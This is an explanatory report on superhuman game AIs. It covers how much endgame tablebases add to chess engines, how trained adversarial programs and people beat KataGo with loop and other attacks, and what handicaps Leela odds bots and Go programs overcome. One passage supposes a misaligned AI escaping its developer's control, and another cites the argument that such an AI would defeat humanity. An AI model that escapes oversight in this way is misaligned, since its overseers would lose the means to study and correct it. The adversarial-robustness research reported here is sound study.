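Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5. In the last test, the copy with tables won 13,853 games, lost 13,671 and drew 22,476, for a score of 50.2%. By then, perfect knowledge of every ending with up to six pieces added almost nothing to the engine's results, at least in fast games against an equal opponent.

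The last test kept its tables on a fast solid-state drive, while the earlier tests kept them in memory, which an engine can read more quickly. Slower reads leave the engine less time to search, so the information itself may be worth a little more than 1.3 Elo.

### Skilled endgame play or rare endings?

The gain could be small because engines already play these endings well, or because few games depend on them. Each explanation seems to account for a different part of the results.

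The gain was never large, partly because few games depend on these endings. Even Stockfish 9, which gained more from the tables than any other released version, gained only about 16.5 Elo, or 2.4 points per 100 games. The engine still played these endings imperfectly at that time, but perfect play in them seldom changed the result. Most games were presumably decided earlier or reached endings that the engine could already handle. Relevant decisions are also rare in human tournament games. Anderson and colleagues found fewer than one per game, although a single ending can contain dozens. Players often resign or agree to a draw before so few pieces remain.

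But rarity doesn't easily explain why the gain fell from about 16 Elo to about 1. The openings and time limits stayed essentially the same, so games probably didn't become ten times less likely to depend on a six-piece ending. The engine did change, and the gain more than halved between Stockfish 11 and 12, when the developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. Leela's tests also show that a good network rarely makes a mistake in the simplest endings, even with a short search.

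Two older experiments with a version close to Stockfish 10 support this explanation, though less clearly. In fast games, four-piece tables added nothing, five-piece tables added about 9 Elo and six-piece tables about 20. The engine apparently already played four-piece endings about as well without tables, but the pattern could also arise because larger endings are more common. With six times as much time, the gain from six-piece tables fell to about 10.5 Elo. Part of that drop comes from a higher share of draws, but extra time also lets an engine calculate results it would otherwise need the table for.

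No one has published a count of how often the test games depended on the tables, so a change in that frequency may still have played some part. For instance, newer versions might decide more games before the endgame.

Engines may also have learned from the tables indirectly. In the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), one contributor said that engines' networks were trained on data that included information from tables. If so, that information still helped the engines, but through their evaluations, which left less for the tables to add during a game. The contributor gave no measurements of the effect.

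These results don't show that engines have mastered endings in general. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a winning position in which an engine without the larger tables moves its pieces aimlessly for about 100 moves. In the *Tablebase suggestion* discussion, the user Ajedrecista posted a ten-piece ending from one of his own games that he considered a draw with only one correct move. Stockfish 18 found the move and correctly evaluated the position as equal, but its evaluation then moved away from a draw for several minutes before returning. It ranked the correct move first throughout, so the change in evaluation wouldn't have affected its play.

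### What this implies about solving chess

If the tables add little mainly because few games depend on six-piece endings, we can learn almost nothing from their low value about the value of solving chess. A complete solution could be worth far more than 16 Elo because it would apply to every move of every game, including openings and crowded middlegames, where engines make many of the mistakes that lose pairs of games.

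If the tables add little because engines already play these endings well, then engines have learned to nearly match a perfect table without storing trillions of positions. If they improve in the same way in the rest of the game, a complete solution might add very little by the time anyone found it. But this extrapolates from the part of chess with the fewest pieces, where searches can often reach the end of the game. The exact Go endings, where much more search barely helped, are a reason to doubt that it holds everywhere.

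Engines have gained much more from improving their imperfect evaluation of positions, which they use throughout the game, than from endgame tables, which are perfect but cover only its last stage. In very fast games, Stockfish 12 was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings, whereas six-piece tables added at most about 20 Elo in any of the developers' tests.

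## Can a superhuman player still be beaten on equal terms?

Superhuman Go programs can be beaten on equal terms. In 2022, researchers trained a program that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, without a handicap and with KataGo searching far enough ahead to beat any human. The attacking program itself loses to amateurs. KataGo's developer and several research groups have since made the weakness harder to exploit, but newly trained attackers have beaten every defence they were tested against.

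### Average strength and exploitability

A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has actually met. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will score 50% in a crowd that chooses evenly among the three, which earns an average rating, but will lose every game to the first opponent who notices. Exploitability measures this danger. It is how much a player would lose to an opponent who knows its strategy and responds as well as possible:

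exploitability of s = max over strategies t of u(t, s) − v,

where u(t, s) is the average score of strategy t against strategy s, and v is the average score of each of two perfect players. If the players take turns going first, v is half a point per game. The rock player has an exploitability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the worst possible. A player who follows a solution has an exploitability of 0, because the solution guarantees the game value against everyone, including opponents nobody has met yet.

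A program that does well against familiar opponents may still be easy to exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against such opponents can reward brittle players, which profit from those opponents' particular mistakes but are open to a counter-attack. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, programs with nearly equal results against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. This result comes from a single training run per program.

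Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. Go has about 10^172 positions, so nobody can find the best possible opponent for KataGo. But any opponent that beats KataGo gives a lower bound on its exploitability. If an attacker averages 0.97 points per game, where 0.5 is an even score, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47.

### The attack on KataGo

No program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, so KataGo had to have weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tests whether anyone could find one with reasonable effort.

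Programs like KataGo normally train by playing themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their attacker play a frozen copy of KataGo, and trained it only on the attacker's moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team had to be able to run the network on any position but didn't need to see its weights. The attacker began with random play and would have lost almost every game to the finished program, so the team started it against early public versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper searches as it improved.

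The first attacker arranged the board so that KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker then passed too and won, because a game of Go ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo. When KataGo followed a simple rule against passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

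The team trained another attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. This took 2,223 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of KataGo's own training, and produced an attacker that won by capturing stones. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one game in which the attacker let KataGo dominate the centre and then, from move 74, began using stones that had seemed dead. Over more than 100 moves, it gradually surrounded a closed loop of KataGo's stones. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is typically above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the loop.

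More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they rest on 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move throughout, and searching more didn't improve its results.

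The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of ratings could predict all these results.

KataGo isn't the only program with this kind of problem. Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker from a separate team, Timbers and colleagues, won 90% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero when the copy didn't search and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions.

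### Why the network misjudges loops

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers a partial explanation in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players' rule of thumb is that an eye is usually false, rather than real, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule fails for a group that forms a loop, which can survive with two eyes that both look false.

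Loops are rare in normal games, so few appear in a network's training data. The network apparently applies patterns it learned from ordinary groups, which give the wrong answer for loops. Wu says people can be fooled at first too, but usually understand the idea once someone explains it. He adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

Search probably does little to correct the error because the same network evaluates the position where each line of search stops. KataGo's search combines evaluations with the same fault until a line reaches the capture.

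The method is simple enough for a person to use without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their games on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

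Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. People could adapt the attack more easily, and other players have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

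In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version won all 50 games against the original attacker while searching only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, it started winning again with a slightly different loop.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case, because the programs are already far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and even novices can learn to avoid the trap.

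Their first new defence was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, train a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo soon learned to beat the current attacker in more than 95% of games, but it still often lost to the next one.

The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might evaluate a group from local features and fail to detect that the group forms a loop. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that won two of three games against Go professionals, and then trained an attacker that beat it.

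| Target | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with some attack positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in this table used some form of loop. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift attack" on the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Its play relied on taking one back, but the rule against repeating a position made that illegal, so one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

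The defences did make attacks harder. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against the final version from the arms race, using less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. This attacker won 81% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions, but only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096.

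Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, and it lost to Wang's original attacker in 70% of games started from 24 positions that already contained a loop. Self-play therefore can't be the whole cause. Loops are rare in human games too, so a simpler explanation is that neither kind of training includes enough of them.

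Ju and colleagues also built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and it lost only 24% of games from the same positions. This is an improvement, but they didn't train a new attacker against it. KataGo's developer had stopped the original attacker almost completely, but that protection failed once the attacker adapted.

Wu said in the 2026 interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because loops can combine with other features of the board in too many ways to cover by hand. The KataGo project later released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they make fewer errors in complicated fights but gives no results for loops. The transformer that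 Tseng and colleagues trained was still vulnerable, so the new networks may be too.

Exact calculation avoids this problem, at least for part of the board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of what learned evaluations miss, and examines programs that prove whether a particular group can survive. The programs solved 83 problems on the full-size board. Each proof holds against every reply, but only for the group it covers.

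A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo may have only one or two faults, which more training could fix, or it may have so many that someone can always train a new attacker. There is some evidence for each. Most of the effective attacks use loops, and some now take more compute to train, which suggests a limited problem. But the passing trick and the gift attack don't involve loops, and attackers keep finding forms of the loop that the latest defence doesn't cover.

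Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Chess engines also misjudge some positions, such as fortresses, but they rarely lose games because of these errors.

### Are there fewer cycles near perfect play?

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, forming a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call strength "transitive" when a player who beats a second player also beats everyone the second player beats, which rules out such cycles.

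Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are common at middling strength and rare among the best players. The spinning top is a picture of all the possible strategies for a game, in which height shows strength and width shows how many strategies of similar strength form cycles. It is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

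Czarnecki and colleagues proved that games such as Go contain enormous cycles. Suppose each player begins by filling 180 points on its own half of the board. The order in which it fills them can identify its strategy, and there are more than 2^1000 possible orders. Once the players have identified each other, they look up their pairing in a prearranged table and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. This forms a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible person would play this way, so they place these strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top.

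*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) found evidence, though not proof, that players form fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles near perfect play. It studied nine games, including Connect Four, StarCraft II and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of them, the researchers created about 1,000 players by varying how far search programs looked ahead and adding some randomness. They then found a mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, removed everyone in it, and repeated the process with the rest. If strength were perfectly transitive, with no cycles, each mixture would contain a single player. The mixtures were largest at middling strength and much smaller near the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 records of online xiangqi (Chinese chess) games.

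Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against this picture, because KataGo is far stronger than any human and still belongs to a cycle. A perfect player cannot belong to a cycle, because it never loses a colour-reversed pair of games. The disagreement is about how close to perfect play a program must be before cycles become rare.

KataGo may be further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. The tests may also have missed cycles near the top, because most of them used ordinary search programs or human players, not players trained to beat one particular opponent. Such a sample would almost never include a player like Wang's attacker, which is terrible at Go in general but very good against KataGo. The StarCraft II players are an exception, because they came from AlphaStar, a learning system whose training included "exploiters", programs meant to find weaknesses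 in the other players.

Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that people had found ways to exploit a strong program for the video game Dota 2, and suggested that cycles may cause more trouble for learning programs than for people. Their account may still describe players who are simply trying to play well, but it doesn't guarantee that a superhuman program is safe from an opponent who has studied it.

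A program can play almost perfectly in normal games and still have a serious weakness. Wu guesses that the best 9×9 Go programs, when they search millions of positions per move, make no real mistakes in many of their games. A weakness that appears only in positions ordinary opponents never aim for has almost no effect on a program's rating until someone finds it.

### Who could find such a weakness?

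KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang's attack, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. Wu already knew that Go networks had trouble with loops, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had turned this into a way of winning. To find one, they needed a frozen copy of KataGo, unlimited games against it, its network's predictions for any position they chose, and years of processor time. Throughout those three years, KataGo had a decisive advantage over every human it played. The same program then lost that advantage, but only against people who had learned the method.

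The attack is far easier to use than to find. Pelrine needed only the records of the attacker's games. Other people used a method discovered on KataGo to beat FineArt, whose code isn't public. Keeping a program private therefore offers limited protection if a similar one is public.

Anyone with enough computing power can search for weaknesses in a program they can run. If the program is private, only its developer and people the developer allows can do this directly. Someone who meets the program only in ordinary games can't replay a position thousands of times or test how the program would play in a different one. The search also becomes harder if the program learns from its defeats, and Tseng and colleagues suggest updating programs during use as a possible defence.

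The developer of a misaligned AI system would have better access than Wang's team did, because it would have the network's weights and could test as many copies as it could afford to run. People facing a system that had escaped its developer's control might have only a few encounters with it, and the system could change its behaviour after each one. They would be in a much better position if they still had a copy of it, or a closely related system, to study.

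## How large a handicap can superior skill overcome?

If a decisive advantage depends only on the skill gap between two players, a much stronger player should be able to start with fewer pieces and still win. The best chess engines can do this. A version of Leela Chess Zero built for handicap games beats elite grandmasters in fast games when it starts without a knight, and usually beats them even without a rook. The handicap it can overcome is much smaller when its human opponents have hours to think, and with enough pieces missing it can lose to a near-beginner.

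### An amateur against Stockfish

In chess, a starting disadvantage is called "odds", and a player who begins without a queen gives queen odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested what odds an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14. The experiment was partly a response to the argument that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity however few resources it had.

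An online calculator put titotal at about 1100 on the World Chess Federation's scale, and Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549. For a gap that large, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one point in 1.3 million games, although it is unreliable at such extremes. Missing pieces changed the results completely:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
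| Two bishops | Wins in about half the games |
| Rook | A first draw after about 20 games and a first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | Losses in every game |

Playing without two bishops hurt Stockfish far more than playing without a rook, although two bishops are usually counted as six points and a rook as five. A rook starts in the corner behind its own pawns and often does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the deficit.

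With an extra queen, the amateur titotal avoided risks and traded pieces whenever possible. titotal started with 39 points of material against the engine's 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with.

The samples are small, and Stockfish had only about a second per move, although titotal still won easily at queen odds when Stockfish had longer. A bigger problem is that Stockfish wasn't designed to play at a handicap. Its search assumes that the opponent will play the best reply Stockfish itself can find. Without a queen, every line seems to lose, so the engine picks the one that looks least bad against near-perfect play. If one difficult reply refutes a trap, Stockfish may reject it, even though almost every amateur would fall into it. The plain perfect player in nine men's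 morris drew with novices for a similar reason.

In the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), the chess programmer Kaufman gave the example of a position where Black had to choose between a rook move that lost the rook and a king move that allowed a forced checkmate. An engine that assumes perfect replies chooses the rook move. Kaufman preferred the king move, because losing the rook was like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice that began the checkmate.

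### What is a knight worth?

The rating gap that a handicap makes up for depends on how good the players are. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated who could give whom a knight and still have an even game:

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Value of the knight (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

One estimate puts the value of a one-knight head start at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that an extra knight rarely decides the game, while a strong player keeps the knight and eventually wins with it.

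This explains why titotal, when given queen odds, often lost to their father as a child but beat a far stronger opponent as an adult. By then, titotal knew how to use the extra queen. A given amount of material therefore doesn't offset a fixed amount of skill, even within one game, because extra resources are worth more to someone who already plays competently.

### Programming an engine to expect mistakes

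Leela's developers have changed the engine in three ways to make it better at giving odds. The first was a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker by a chosen number of Elo points. The engine then prefers complicated positions, where the weaker player may go wrong, to quiet ones that would be drawn between equals. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the odds bots relied on this setting alone for their first year.

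By early 2024, Leela Chess Zero could trouble masters even when it started the game without a knight. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the knight-odds bot played at about 2630 on the World Chess Federation's scale in games with at least five minutes plus five seconds per move, and at about 2700 in faster games. With one minute plus one second per move, it won 178 games, drew two and lost none against strong opponents. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) discusses a public knight-odds match against the Czech grandmaster in March 2024.

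The second change was to train networks specifically for handicap games. A Leela network played without one of its pieces against another network that imitated strong human players. The two never swapped sides, so the Leela network learned only to play the handicapped side against human-like replies. Because the developers started from a network that already played well, they needed only 100,000 to 500,000 games instead of the millions needed to train one from scratch.

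Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the new knight-odds network won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. The best previous result at that speed was the engine Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three matches against grandmasters. The Lenderman match was unofficial, and he reportedly began to play too fast after ten games, so the score probably overstates the network's strength.

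The third change dealt with a fault in the odds bots' search. Searching more positions made the bots play better up to a point, and then worse. Leela's search follows one line of play at a time and updates its estimate of every move along the way. On the opponent's turns, it increasingly explores the replies that turn out best for the opponent, so the imagined opponent becomes stronger as the search continues. Eventually this imagined opponent refutes every trap, and the bot goes back to playing like an ordinary engine.

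Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by limiting how good the imagined opponent can become. The search examines the opponent's replies in the usual way for the first N visits to a position and then freezes the proportions. From then on it picks reply a with probability

P(a) = n(a)/N,

where n(a) is the number of those first N visits that went to reply a. Suppose N is 10, and eight visits went to a tempting capture and two to a quiet defence. The search will go on assuming that the opponent captures 80% of the time, even if thousands of later visits show that the capture loses. It still examines the engine's own moves without any such limit, so the bot can think for a long time about how to punish an opponent who thinks only briefly.

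Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching more than 800 positions hurt the engine under ordinary search, because it made the engine's model of its opponent less accurate, but helped it greatly under the new method. Switching to the new method also added about 150 Elo against people online, so the gain was not limited to the test opponent.

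These methods can make a bot choose moves that are wrong against good play. In one of Joshi's games, an ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the position level. Search-contempt, with N set to 5, pushed a pawn instead, because the resulting position looked slightly favourable at first glance. A deeper search rated that position at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The pawn move works only if the opponent makes the same misjudgement. In the *One million games* discussion, one of the bots' developers said that the search now divides its effort between the frozen replies and ordinary ones to prevent most blunders of this kind, but that a long search still refutes its own tricks.

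Some of the odds bots' habits, such as avoiding even trades, are sound against any opponent. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four. In his team's tests, the odds bots were far better than any normal engine at giving odds to networks trained on human games. He thinks their advantage would be smaller but still clear against traditional engines.

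Kaufman recalled in March 2025 that ten years earlier the best engine could barely give a knight to a player rated about 2100 in slow games. By the end of 2025 he estimated that Leela could give a knight to a player rated about 2600. Ordinary engines also improved over that decade, but much of the gain at knight odds came from teaching an engine what people get wrong. Any list of the handicaps that engines can overcome therefore reflects what developers have tried so far, and the true limits may be higher.

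### How much material can the bots give?

In March 2025, just after the search-contempt upgrade, Kaufman estimated the rating a person would need to score 50% against each bot, with five minutes per game plus three seconds per move. The figures are blitz ratings on Lichess, which run higher than the World Chess Federation's:

| Handicap | Rating needed for an even score |
|---|---|
| Knight | 3200 |
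| Rook | 3050 |
| Queen | 2550 |

Carlsen was rated 3131 on that list, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match at knight odds. Kaufman thought that perhaps the top five blitz players in the world would win at rook odds, and that a typical international master would win at queen odds.

The difference between a knight and a rook is surprisingly small. Kaufman argues that the usual piece values apply to endgames. At the start of a game, if the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as one, he values a knight at about 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. On that scale, each extra pawn's worth of handicap lowers the break-even rating by roughly 125 to 150 points. (He derived the piece values partly from the bots' results, so the neat fit isn't independent evidence.)

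Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, tested several of the bots in 2025. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two. He did much worse in a knight-odds match with three minutes plus two seconds per move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first of 16 games, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. Players from the world's top 50 had done even worse, scoring 4% with no wins in 80 earlier games against the same version.

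Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook. At the same speed, he won two games, drew five and lost seven, even though he also had the advantage of moving first in eight of them. The bot had a faster graphics card by then, but Kaufman thought this probably made only a modest difference.

Both matches were fast, so it was unclear how much time pressure had helped the bots. An event in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested rook odds in slow games. Each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. The 17 players had an average rating of 2166, and the strongest was an international master rated 2463.

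The bot scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 Elo and a performance rating of 2321. It played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to a dozen games at once. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and may have been better than their ratings, so the bot's performance rating could be too low. Allowing for this, the organisers estimated that an international master rated about 2400 would be a fair opponent for the bot in slow games.

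In the most lopsided recent contest, in March 2026, the bot started without its queen and the human without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, most played with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. After several more days and 400 more games, Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster with a federation blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, scoring 20 points to the bot's 14.

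Xiong finished his first day with a losing record. His final score was only about one standard error above even, so luck may have contributed. The next best player, an international master, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

### What still defeats the bots

The handicap an engine can overcome depends heavily on how long its human opponent has to think. Against top-50 grandmasters, the rook-odds bot won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost nine, a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2321, almost 600 points lower. The bot played at about the same speed in both, so the drop reflects how much better people play when they have time to think. In a 60-move game, a player had two hours in Jerusalem and five minutes in blitz, a 24-fold difference. If players used all of their time, each doubling of it lowered the bot's performance rating by about 130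 points.

The two groups of opponents were very different, and the young players in Jerusalem may have made the gap look too large. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better in slow chess than in blitz, so most of the drop is expected. According to Leela Chess Zero's update, if a player can beat a bot in a slow game, there must be some faster speed at which the contest is fair.

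Accurate play also defeats the bots. Lichess scores players' accuracy by comparing their moves with an engine's. In Jerusalem nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores as high as 92%. A player who starts with an extra rook and never lets the win slip will get a high score almost by definition, so the threshold is partly built into the measure. The losing scores are more informative. Strong players made few mistakes by ordinary standards, but the bot gradually reduced its deficit until one serious error made the game close and a few smaller errors decided it.

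Its 18 wins came mostly from complicated tactics that masters can usually see when they have enough time. The five people who beat it found ways to simplify into winning endgames, as titotal did against Stockfish. Every trade removes some of the complications that favor the stronger player, so the weaker player may do well to give back some material to simplify the position. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players often gave back so much that they were only a piece ahead, and then failed to win the endgame. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average.

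A defender who only wants to draw has an even easier task. The bots' play assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so they often allow a draw by repetition when they are still far behind. One forum contributor with a Lichess rating of 2082, about a thousand points below Kaufman's break-even figure, drew three blitz games in a row at rook odds by locking the pawns and moving his king back and forth between two squares.

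Familiarity with the bots also helps. Xiong said his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot were useful preparation. The knight-odds bot still plays ordinary openings, some of which are dangerous for it if the position opens up early, so a patient opponent can look for a line that gives a winning advantage every time.

Almost anyone can win if the handicap is large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, needed nine attempts and about 40 minutes to beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter had learned some advice from chess books and videos, such as keeping pieces defended and trading when ahead. The bot had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and it soon ran out of ways to create threats.

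### How reliable are the online results?

By December 2025 people had played more than a million games against Leela's odds bots, but they had chosen when to play, at what handicap and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts some of these games by handicap, time limit and human rating, and says the totals are probably biased in the bot's favour. People who start winning often stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who are losing keep trying. Players also tend to copy the bot's fast pace and so play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch.

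These effects could be large. The author guessed that ratings calculated from the data were a couple of hundred points too high. One person who played more than a thousand games caused a visible spike in the results for a whole rating band.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Another commenter played about 70 games at queen odds and stopped once their score passed 50%. The prize challenge similarly ended as soon as someone succeeded. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems by fixing the players, schedule and incentives in advance, but it produced only 31 games at rook odds. It is still the best evidence that rook odds are not enough to protect an average master.

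### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, a weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. A two-stone handicap gives Black, the weaker player, two moves in a row at the start, and White gives up nearly all of the usual compensation for moving second. The extra move and the lost compensation are together worth about 18 points.

Go programs also need special training to play well from behind. A program that optimizes only its chance of winning has little to guide its choice when every move seems to lose. KataGo also optimizes its score, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits this for its strong moves from a great disadvantage. KataGo's developer later added a handicap mode, for which the program trains against copies of itself that search less and learns which aggressive moves work against an opponent who can't calculate as much.

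In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He had five hours per game, while KataGo moved within 20 seconds, according to Live in the Future. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers meant the stones and the extra time to give the two sides a roughly equal chance.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, which *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) called another failure to get past the wall of AI. Two days later he won by 4.5 points, which *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) described as the first official win by any player against KataGo. He won the last game by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

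The result surprised people who follow Go, because professionals usually lose at this handicap. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, says that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. Those games allow a minute per move and carry little or no prize money. Shin is also much stronger than a typical professional.

By Morse's account, Shin won in much the same way that humans beat Leela. In the second game, he steered play into a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised, partly from studying KataGo's analysis. It filled much of the board and left the program less room to catch up. In the third, he deliberately gave up a few points at a time to simplify the position. He didn't use the loop attack that had beaten earlier versions of KataGo.

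KataGo may not have been playing at its strongest. Morse believes the organisers had its handicap mode turned off, although its strange third move in the first game made him suspect the mode was on. Shin also suspected it was on, and said afterwards that the move had upset his judgement. Because he expected tricks, he played too defensively, then too aggressively.

Weaker professionals need more stones, especially in fast games. In April 2026 the organisers of an event called BlueSpot tested an AI against professionals from roughly 313th to 446th in the world rankings. The AI ran on a single graphics card, and the players had five minutes plus three 30-second periods, according to Startup Recipe. The organisers changed the handicap by one stone after each game. xela (2026), in *Code Name*, counted the results:

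| Handicap | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 |

Seven games are too few to show much more than that the break-even handicap was probably around four or five stones. In the forum discussion *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, one Go player thought the AI was choosing trick moves over good ones, and that players used to large handicaps could answer them by playing solidly and keeping every group safe. The same contributor found basic errors in both five-stone losses.

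### Why the number of stones must level off

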